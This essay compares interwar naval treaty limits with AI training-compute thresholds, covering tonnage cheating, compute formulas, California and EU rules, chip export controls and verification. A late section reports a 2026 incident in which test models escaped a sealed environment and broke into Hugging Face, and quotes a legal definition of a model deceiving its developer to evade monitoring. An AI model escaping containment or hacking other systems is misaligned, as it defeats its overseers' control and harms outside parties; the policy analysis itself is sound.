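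The dimensions were a partial check on tonnage, because a hull's length, beam and draught limit how much water it can displace. Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, told the Admiralty that the *Scharnhorst* was 226 metres long and 30 metres wide, with a draught of 7.5 metres and a displacement of 26,000 tons, according to an item on the naval-history blog Warshipsresearch (2025). The true draught was 8.55 metres. Anyone could estimate the length and beam from a photograph, but the draught was under water, so the navy falsified that figure.

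The false figures for *Bismarck* did not quite agree with each other. *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives the area of her hull at the waterline as 5,740 square metres, so each metre of draught supported about 5,800 tons. The navy understated her draught by 0.79 metres, which accounts for about 4,600 tons, but it understated her weight by 6,700 tons. At the declared draught, her real hull would have displaced at least 37,000 tons, not the declared 35,000. But an outsider would have needed to know the shape of the hull below the waterline to work this out. The shallow draught did not look suspicious either, since Raeder's navy had to use the shallow mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade.

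Measuring *Bismarck* afloat would not have settled it either. NavWeaps gives her draught as 28.5 feet at standard displacement and 32.8 feet at full load, a difference of 1.3 metres. The lie about her draught was smaller than the change from filling her tanks. Excluding fuel was fair to the Americans, but it meant that no navy could check a rival's figure by looking at the ship unless it also knew how much oil she had aboard.

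After *Bismarck* sank, the Daily Express (1941) quoted a British officer who had watched the sinking and thought the ship might be "nearer 50,000 tons" than the declared 35,000. NavWeaps lists it at 50,129 tons fully loaded for battle, about 15,100 more than declared. Some 8,500 tons of the difference were fuel and other weight that the treaty excluded. Germany had deliberately left the remaining 6,700 tons out of the declared figure.

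Navies sometimes got a closer look. In 1936 an explosion damaged *Gorizia*, one of the *Zara* class, and she had to dock at Gibraltar, where the British could establish that she was over 10,000 tons. More often the evidence was that a ship seemed to carry too much for her declared tonnage. A 1938 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, noted that British designers had managed only twelve 6-inch guns on 9,000 tons, while the *Mogamis* had fifteen guns of about that size on a supposed 8,500. The writer accepted the 8,500 figure and concluded that the ships were top-heavy. By October 1942 American intelligence was overestimating the class, which the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) puts at 14,000 tons. Its *Tirpitz* (1942) gives *Bismarck*'s sister 41,500 tons, which is almost exactly right, but by then the United States and Germany were at war.

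A ship's visible size limited how far a navy could cheat. Naval Gazing estimates that a false draught could hide perhaps 30 per cent of extra weight, and that anything more would have become obvious. Its *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) adds that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton one with 10-inch guns. No class in the table is more than about a third over its declared weight, which fits the 30 per cent estimate.

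### Two ways to count a training run

Someone who knows a model's size and how much text its developer trained it on can estimate the training compute from those two numbers. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, so each weight costs six operations per token:

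C ≈ 6 × P × T

where C is training compute, P the number of weights (also called parameters) and T the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, with 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a bit over a third of the American one.

The other method starts from the hardware:

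C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for this model. Running constantly at a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The first estimate therefore implies utilisation of about 34 per cent.

The two methods need different information, so each can be used to check the other. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation, and the estimate is 2.8 × 10^25 operations at 25 per cent and twice that at 50 per cent. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the laws count an operation on either as one operation. The formula based on weights and tokens needs neither the utilisation nor the number format.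 However, some models use only some of their weights for each token, and P then has to count only those weights, which may be a small fraction of the published size. The formula also covers only the main training run, so reinforcement learning and other later work have to be added separately.

### What the legal totals include

California's definition, reprinted by the California Department of Technology, covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the count by switching between them. It does not mention computation used for failed runs, small preliminary experiments or generating artificial training data. It also does not make clear whether reinforcement learning includes the computation a model uses to attempt tasks or only the computation that adjusts its weights.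 For a model that makes long attempts, including them could raise the total substantially.

The definition of a frontier developer leaves another gap. It covers a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute on it to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. But neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so on a plain reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

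European rules count earlier stages of a model's development. Under a recital of the AI Act, part of the introductory text that guides how courts read the law, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both ways of estimating the total and allow an error of up to 30 per cent, a wider margin than the German navy took.

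The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This limit is high for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify that model, more than the whole European threshold for systemic risk, and stay below the limit. The Commission has a fair reason for this approach, since it would make little sense to impose a provider's duties on thousands of small firms for adapting a large model.

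The choice of what to count matters most in distillation. Suppose a developer has a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens, then trains a 70-billion-weight student on them from scratch. Writing the text takes two operations per weight per token, or 8.1 × 10^23. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10^23. Under the European approach, the student's total is the sum, about 1.2 × 10^24. California's list plainly covers only the second figure. Neither the recital nor California's definition mentions the compute used to train the teacher, which at 3.8 × 10^25 is about thirty times the student's European total. Counting it would also be absurd, because every student of the same teacher would then be over the European threshold, however small and weak.

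### Who can check a developer's figure

Shipyards built battleships over several years in view of foreign attachés. AI developers report their training totals to regulators but mostly keep them from the public, along with the numbers of weights and tokens that would let others calculate them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, Britain and the 2023 American order all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The naval limits of 1922 had the same weakness. California at least requires its Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify the definitions when it recommends changes to them each year.

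Cloud companies already record for billing which chips a customer used and for how long, which are the first two terms of the hardware formula. Ansari rates these records as usable now, though they do not cover developers that own their chips. Electricity use is harder to hide, but a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation. The chips used to train Llama draw up to 700 watts each, so a cluster of 16,000 would use up to about 270,000 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling. In tests with cooperative users, software that analyses power and network traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who split up or disguise their work.

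The most direct check would be a counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and users can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Better instruments would not end the argument, as the nuclear test-ban talks show. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government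 could accept. The treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare any training run above a set amount of compute. He warns that the evidence an inspector needs can also reveal things the other side wants to keep secret. Chip counts and network traffic can confirm the size of a run, but they can also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis makes this worse, because a monitor that can spot a forbidden run in the data can also infer a laboratory's schedule from it. Opponents of an agreement can always point to some remaining way to cheat and demand more access. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed to explosions muffled in huge underground cavities, which were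 physically possible but hard to carry out. More access raises the fear of spying, so each side restricts what it shares, which increases doubt and leads to stronger demands for access.

That loop depends on the two sides being rivals. California can order a company to keep records without wanting to attack it, and its regulators can keep trade secrets confidential. Daley's warning about politics still applies to a domestic law, since companies and their critics will argue over how much checking is enough, but the fear of espionage mostly does not. Under a treaty, both concerns apply in full.

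Training compute has one advantage over tonnage: small lies about it gain little. *Bismarck* exceeded its declared weight by about a fifth, which gave Germany 6,700 tons more ship. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, 20 per cent more training compute lowers a model's loss by less than 1 per cent. A checker can therefore tolerate the errors in the hardware formula and look for runs several times larger than declared. Those should show up in chip and electricity use, provided somebody is monitoring it during the run.

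Inspectors have less time to catch a forbidden training run than they had to catch an oversized battleship. Germany laid *Bismarck*'s keel in July 1936 and commissioned her in August 1940, while Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 80 days on 16,000 chips. Daley points out that a regime that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants proof of what the chips are doing during the run.

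## Setting the number

After choosing what to count and how to define it, a government must pick a number. The negotiators of 1921 based theirs mostly on ships that were already afloat or that somebody badly wanted to build. American officials did much the same with computer chips in 2022. Governments also based the AI thresholds on existing models, but the Americans set theirs above every model of 2023 and the Europeans set theirs just below the largest.

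### 35,000 tons and one Japanese battleship

Hughes planned to leave each of the three main navies with a single battleship designed after the 1916 Battle of Jutland between Britain and Germany. Britain would keep *Hood*, the United States *Maryland* and Japan *Nagato*. *Maryland* weighed 32,600 tons and carried eight 16-inch guns, while *Nagato* weighed 33,800 tons and carried eight of almost the same size. A ceiling of 35,000 tons and 16 inches left room for both, with a little to spare.

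The same ceiling ruled out nearly every capital ship in the yards. The United States was building six battleships of 43,200 tons with twelve 16-inch guns each, and Britain had just ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons. *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was the only ship in service over the limit, and the treaty let Britain keep her.

Hughes had proposed ceilings of 500,000 tons for America and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, but trades made so that Japan could keep *Mutsu* raised them to 525,000 and 315,000. According to Naval Gazing, the Japanese delegates pointed out that *Mutsu*, a sister of *Nagato*, had entered service a few weeks earlier. Schoolchildren had given much of the money for her, and scrapping her would have badly hurt public morale. In return, the United States finished *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, two sisters of *Maryland* that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain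 got its two new battleships.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of American tonnage, which its navy had calculated it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would take 60 per cent if it had to. Japan accepted 60 in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific. The ratio was not based on what each country could afford, since Japan's economy was only 18 per cent the size of America's, according to Naval Gazing.

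The 35,000-ton limit forced Britain's naval architects, who had been designing a 48,000-ton ship that could exceed 30 knots, to fit the same nine 16-inch guns into a hull more than a quarter smaller. They put all three main turrets ahead of the bridge to shorten the length that needed the thickest armour, and accepted a speed of 23 knots. They were so careful to save weight that *Nelson* and *Rodney* came out at about 33,500 tons, under the limit.

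### The largest cruiser becomes the ordinary one

Britain had designed the *Hawkins* class during the First World War to hunt German raiders on distant oceans. These ships weighed about 9,800 tons and had 7.5-inch guns, much bigger than most other cruisers of the time. The American *Omaha* weighed 7,050 tons and the standard British light cruisers between 4,000 and 5,000, all with 6-inch guns. Britain would not accept a rule that outlawed some of its newest ships. American officers had already been studying a cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the delegates rounded the *Hawkins* figures up to those numbers.

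This put the limit at the top of the existing range, and within five years it was the normal size. Britain, Japan and France all laid down cruisers of the new type in late 1924, Italy followed in early 1925 and the United States in October 1926. Because the 8-inch gun outranged the 6-inch, a navy that ordered a 7,000-ton cruiser risked having it meet a ship that could beat it. Total cruiser tonnage was not capped, so building smaller ships saved money but did not free up tonnage for other ships.

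The treaty limited each ship's weight and gun size and left designers free to decide the rest. The table compares three of the resulting ships and gives the year each entered service.

| | *Kent* (Britain, 1928) | *Pensacola* (United States, 1930) | *Myōkō* (Japan, 1929) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main guns | eight 8-inch | ten 8-inch | ten 7.9-inch, later replaced by 8-inch |
| Top speed | 31.5 knots | 32.5 knots | about 35.5 knots |
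| Side armour | 1 inch; up to 4 inches around the magazines | 2.5 to 4 inches | 4 inches |
| Standard displacement | about 9,800 tons | 9,100 tons | about 11,000 tons |

Britain wanted ships for long patrols in bad weather, so it used its tonnage on a tall, roomy hull with almost no side armour. The Americans gave priority to guns. Their designers were so afraid of exceeding the limit that *Pensacola* was finished about 900 tons under it, weight that could have gone into protection. *Myōkō* matches or beats the other two in every row of the table partly because she was about 1,000 tons over the limit. None of the three had armour that could stop an 8-inch shell at normal fighting range.

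Cruisers of this kind were odd ships because their armour could not protect them from guns like their own. Navies built dozens of them because of the treaty limit, and the ships then became the subject of the dispute over cruiser numbers at the Geneva and London conferences.

### Chips built to a limit

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and its officials normally refused one. They used two figures to decide which chips counted. One was processing performance:

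processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed for a different number format. The other figure was the rate at which a chip could exchange data with other chips. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips idle.

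The limits were 4,800 for processing performance and 600 gigabytes a second for data transfer. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials had fitted the limits to the A100 as closely as the delegates of 1922 had fitted theirs to the *Hawkins* class.

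But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both figures, so Nvidia had to lower only one. It designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, with their links cut to 400 gigabytes a second and their processing performance unchanged. The rule counted every connection except the one to memory. The H800's link to its host computer added at most 128 gigabytes a second, which brought its total to about 528, still under the limit for connections. Its processing performance was more than three times the limit for that figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to work around the slow links.

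The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however fast it could exchange data with other chips. The department also added a measure of performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small, advanced chips. For chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800, sellers had at least to notify the government. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that range.

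| Chip | Processing performance | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its links to other chips returned to full speed because the export rules no longer counted link speed, and its memory was faster than the H100's. During inference, when a model responds to users, a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was far better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggested.

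In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and interconnect, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That summer the Trump administration reversed course and agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, an H100 with better memory. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, chips still needed a licence from a processing performance of 4,800, but officials were to consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 in processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second in memory speed. The H200 has a processing performance of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The figures for AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, are about 20,900 and 6,000, so this performance limit too was just above that of a product on sale.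 The rule also capped a company's shipments of such a chip to China at half of what it sold in the United States, which limited the total shipped as well as the performance of each chip.

Nvidia could not sell chips above the export threshold to its Chinese customers, so it had good reason to design a chip at 99 per cent of the threshold. A developer close to 10^26 operations has much less reason to trim a training run, because it may lawfully exceed that number.

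### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's officials wrote 10^26 operations into the executive order of October 2023 as a stopgap until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition, which it never finished. The number was convenient because no existing model had reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimates from public information that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model on the market that autumn, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

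| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Relative to 10^25 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | announced December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4 × 10^26 | 40 | 4 |

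A reporting rule is easier to pass if its threshold is above everything that exists, because it imposes no duties on the day it takes effect. Regulators then have to wait for something to cross the threshold. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI counts above 10^26, came out a month after President Trump revoked the order that set that threshold.

When European legislators were finalizing the AI Act in the last weeks of 2023, they wanted it to impose duties on models people were already using. After the deal, the Commission explained that a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A recital of the Act describes the threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

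American state lawmakers copied the federal number. California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. According to the Times of San Diego, people who drafted such rules have admitted that the figures are an "imperfect starting point" for telling the best systems of the day from more powerful future ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American bills tend to set the training threshold high.

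### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models his company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of them were at the frontier. McCandlish, who also helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, is well placed to know.

His short post gives no total for any model, and the public cannot check it. It is also an awkward admission for the company. California's law requires no public report on a model below 10^26, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a competitor in the same position could legally publish nothing. "Most" suggests that at least one Claude model passed 10^26, in which case Anthropic is still a frontier developer and still needs a safety framework.

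How Anthropic counts compute could also matter. California's definition leaves unclear whether the total must include the computation a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. If it must, some of these models might exceed the threshold. McCandlish's post does not discuss this.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts the leading frontier models much higher, at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both men could be right, since they may have different companies in mind. If so, some developers need less than a tenth of the training compute that others use to build models of roughly similar ability. No single number can then separate frontier models from the rest, because a line at 10^26 misses some of them and a line low enough to catch them all also catches models that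 are years old.

### Who would a line at 10^25 catch?

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law with a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Sacks objected on 30 November, after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for legislation. Sacks argued that a line a hundred times below the leading models would cover developers of much weaker systems. In his view, smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for the leading developers, while rich laboratories would easily absorb the cost and gain an advantage.

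A threshold of 10^25 operations would certainly cover weaker systems. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would both exceed it, and both are far behind the models of late 2026. Whether it would also cover small developers depends on the cost of reaching it. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed needs about 8.3 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, a plausible rental price, the run costs about $17 million, before salaries and failed attempts. An independent developer does not spend that much. A well-funded start-up might, and the French company Mistral has. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

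For a company like that, Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $1 million for each model, they would add 6 per cent to the cost of a $17 million run at 10^25, but only 0.06 per cent to a run at 10^27, which would cost about $1.7 billion at the same prices. The burden would also reach more small firms over time. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year, the $17 million run will cost under $5 million after five years.

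But Sacks's objection leaves out that Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. The state laws already test for size with a $500 million revenue threshold, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, highlighted when California passed its act. If a federal law defined "large" in the same way, a start-up could pass 10^25 operations and face only whatever light duties Congress chose to add. Any developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe already faces a 10^25 threshold there.

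Sacks would have a much stronger case if Congress dropped the revenue test, or if a state replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in its existing law. Every developer above the threshold, whatever its size, would then have to report new models and incidents. His suspicion about motives is harder to test. The lower threshold would cover Anthropic's own models, which makes it less likely that Anthropic is seeking an advantage, but Anthropic can bear the cost of compliance better than a start-up can.

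Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a lower threshold does not stay low enough for long. McCandlish gave only an upper bound, so nobody outside the company knows how far below 10^26 operations its models are. In the most favourable case, a frontier model would use 9 × 10^25. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that pace, a developer could match the model with 3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 10^25 after two.

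A legal definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, and one that is too narrow lets dangerous models through (Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, 2026). For a trigger threshold with a revenue test, missing dangerous models is much more serious. Based on the figures available in December 2026, 10^25 is the better of the two numbers, provided the revenue test stays.

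### The Hugging Face break-in and the other threshold

A lower compute threshold would not have helped with the most serious AI incident of 2026. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sealed-off computing environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of these incidents triggered California's law. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to announce it.

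The state's explanation was that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold has nothing to do with operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the act recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a death or bodily injury results.
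- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models for a time, but nobody was hurt, and the harm was far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion that define a catastrophic risk. The reporting item about deception comes closest to covering the incident, but it requires the model to have deceived its own developer and to have shown that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Breaking into another company's computers does not by itself meet that test. So OpenAI had nothing to report, and training the models with 10^28 operations would not have changed that.

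California had considered a broader definition of a safety incident. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 training-compute threshold, but its definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. A regulator could have applied that definition to the break-in much more easily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

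Another gap in SB 53 is that it requires a developer to publish its report on a model before releasing or modifying it, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes, and OpenAI's models were still in testing. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had originally opposed the act, and was the first large laboratory to ask for changes to it. Its proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face case, but would not cover a model that escaped from its test environment without touching anyone else's systems.

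The state's own review reached a similar view in November. Its recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting, independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and new emergency powers over dangerous models.

SB 53's high bar for reporting incidents did more damage than its high bar for compute, given the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers do not have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Such a law should collect reports of near misses. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from flights that landed safely after something went wrong, and would learn much less if airlines had to report only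 crashes.

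## Where naval competition went

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in a treaty to build almost no new battleships for a decade, and they soon shifted their spending to other naval projects. Within five years each of them had laid down cruisers of the largest size the treaty allowed. The United States and Japan were converting unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and Japan had started rebuilding old battleships that it could not replace.

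Navies built more ships in classes that had no total limit, improved the ships in classes whose number or size the treaty had fixed, and developed weapons that the treaty did not cover. The treaty does not explain all of this, because some of it was already under way. To tell what the treaty caused, it helps to check whether the navies had started before 1922 and whether anyone outside the limits was doing the same thing.

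### More cruisers

The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total. Hall explains why competition in cruisers was especially hard to stop. Two powers with roughly equal battle fleets could both be secure, because the weaker fleet could stay in harbour behind mines and submarines until it chose to fight. But hunting down one raider takes many ships, so to protect its trade a navy wants several times as many cruisers as its rival, and a cruiser that can guard merchant ships can also attack them. In Hall's view, cruiser building would end only when some power accepted that its own trade was vulnerable.

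British ministers regularly gave Parliament counts of foreign naval building. The first two columns of the table come from Hansard (1925) and Hansard (1930). The last column gives the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns (7.9-inch in the early Japanese ships) that each navy eventually completed.

| | All cruisers laid down, Nov 1918 to Apr 1925 | Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less, laid down 1919 to July 1930 | 8-inch cruisers completed by 1939 |
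|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| United States | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Japan | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| France | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Italy | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The treaty had little to do with the early American and Japanese numbers. All ten American ships in the first column were *Omahas*, which Congress had authorised in 1916. Most of Japan's light cruisers also predated the treaty, and its 1920 building plan had already called for a dozen cruisers.

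The British case is better evidence that the treaty changed what navies built. Britain wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns, yet it laid down none for more than eleven years and built cruisers with 8-inch guns instead. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told the Cabinet in 1927 that the Washington conference had forced the treaty cruiser on Britain.

Japan also switched to larger cruisers, apparently because they cost less per ton. According to Hansard's *Naval Construction*, a Japanese cruiser of 7,100 tons cost 16 to 17 million yen and one of 10,000 tons about 22 million, so about a third more money bought 40 per cent more tonnage. Japan laid down four of the smaller type before moving to the larger one, and as far as the Admiralty knew, it did not plan to go back.

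The United States was slow to join in. Congress authorised eight cruisers and six river gunboats in 1924 (U.S. Naval Institute, *Naval Race*, 1938) but at first funded only two of the cruisers. In February 1927 the British Empire had 11 cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two (Hansard, 1927). American supporters of a bigger navy cited the British and Japanese programmes to make their case. In December 1926 the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee had introduced a bill for ten more 10,000-ton cruisers at a cost of $140 million. Papers Past's *The American Navy* reports that President Coolidge agreed to the bill once he was convinced that Britain and Japan had authorised new cruisers since the conference.

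Most of the effort that had gone into battleships clearly did not reappear as cruisers after the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, puts the capital ships that America, Britain and Japan gave up at 771,000, 591,000 and 415,000 tons, about 1.78 million in all. The 47 cruisers with 8-inch guns that the three navies went on to build totalled roughly 450,000 tons, a quarter of that, and took until 1939 to finish. Many of the scrapped battleships were old, so the comparison is somewhat generous to the treaty. Despite his own figures, Krepon concludes that the treaty re-channelled competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and that the battleship holiday was therefore "a fiction".

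The total number of cruisers did not grow either. Britain had 112 in 1914 and 51 in November 1928, while the United States had 35 and then 32, according to Hansard (1928). Navies would have had to replace their many worn-out ships even without the treaty, and they were doing so with fewer, much stronger ones. The treaty mainly affected the size of the replacements, because it gave every navy the same maximum to build to.

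### Geneva, 1927

Coolidge invited the Washington powers to a second conference, hoping to extend the battleship ratios to smaller ships. France and Italy refused, and the other three met at Geneva on 20 June 1927.

The Americans proposed a total cruiser tonnage of 250,000 to 300,000 each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to heavy cruisers only, and then to limit future cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. They proposed no total tonnage for these smaller ships. Each plan would have let the country that proposed it build the kind of cruiser it preferred. Britain said it needed 15 heavy cruisers and 55 light ones. At 10,000 and 7,500 tons each, that comes to 562,500 tons, nearly twice the top American figure.

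Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained to the conference how the Admiralty arrived at 70:

- A fleet needs five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's 15 capital ships needed 25.
- That left 45 to protect trade.
- At any moment 12 of those would be refitting or refuelling, which left 33.
- Britain had 80,000 miles of sea routes, so each cruiser would cover about 2,500 miles.

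Jellicoe also admitted that raiders would get through anyway, so the calculation could not show that 70 was enough or that 60 was too few. Hall writes that the admirals and politicians making such calculations might as well have asked, "How long is a piece of string?"

The British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise in July. America and Britain would each have had up to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, including 12 heavy cruisers, and Japan 325,000 tons and eight heavy cruisers. All other new cruisers would have carried 6-inch guns. The Americans rejected this because they disliked the better ratio for Japan and thought a 6-inch limit would favour Britain, which could arm dozens of its liners with guns of that size. The conference broke up on 4 August.

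Three American shipbuilding companies had a financial interest in the talks failing, since they had calculated that cruiser limits might cost them as much as $54 million. In March 1927 they hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, who went to Geneva with press credentials and gave reporters tables supporting the American case against Britain. He probably had little effect, since the governments were already far apart. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, attributes the failure more to the political leaders, who had not staked their own prestige on an agreement and made no effort to rescue the talks.

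Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British Treasury, had opposed concessions at Geneva, arguing that if Britain built slowly, the Americans would too. Soon afterward, Time reported that Britain would lay down only one of the three cruisers planned for the next year, while Coolidge was asking Congress for more. By November 1928 the Senate had a bill for 15 cruisers, five a year for three years. Coolidge signed it on 13 February 1929, according to a report in Papers Past. The competition in heavy cruisers continued until the London treaty of 1930 capped their numbers.

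### Carriers from scrapped battlecruisers

The limit on total aircraft carrier tonnage was far above what any navy owned. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), two historians writing for the US Navy, point out that in 1922 the navies had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. An admiral who wanted a large new ship could no longer get a battleship, but he could get a carrier.

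The treaty also let each power convert two capital ships due for scrapping into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The Americans chose the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, and when the earthquake of 1923 wrecked *Amagi*, it used the battleship *Kaga* instead. *Akagi* and *Kaga* had been on Hughes's scrapping list. As a carrier, *Akagi* displaced over 30,000 tons and could reach 31 knots, according to Naval Aviation News. Britain converted the light battlecruisers *Courageous* and *Glorious* from 1924.

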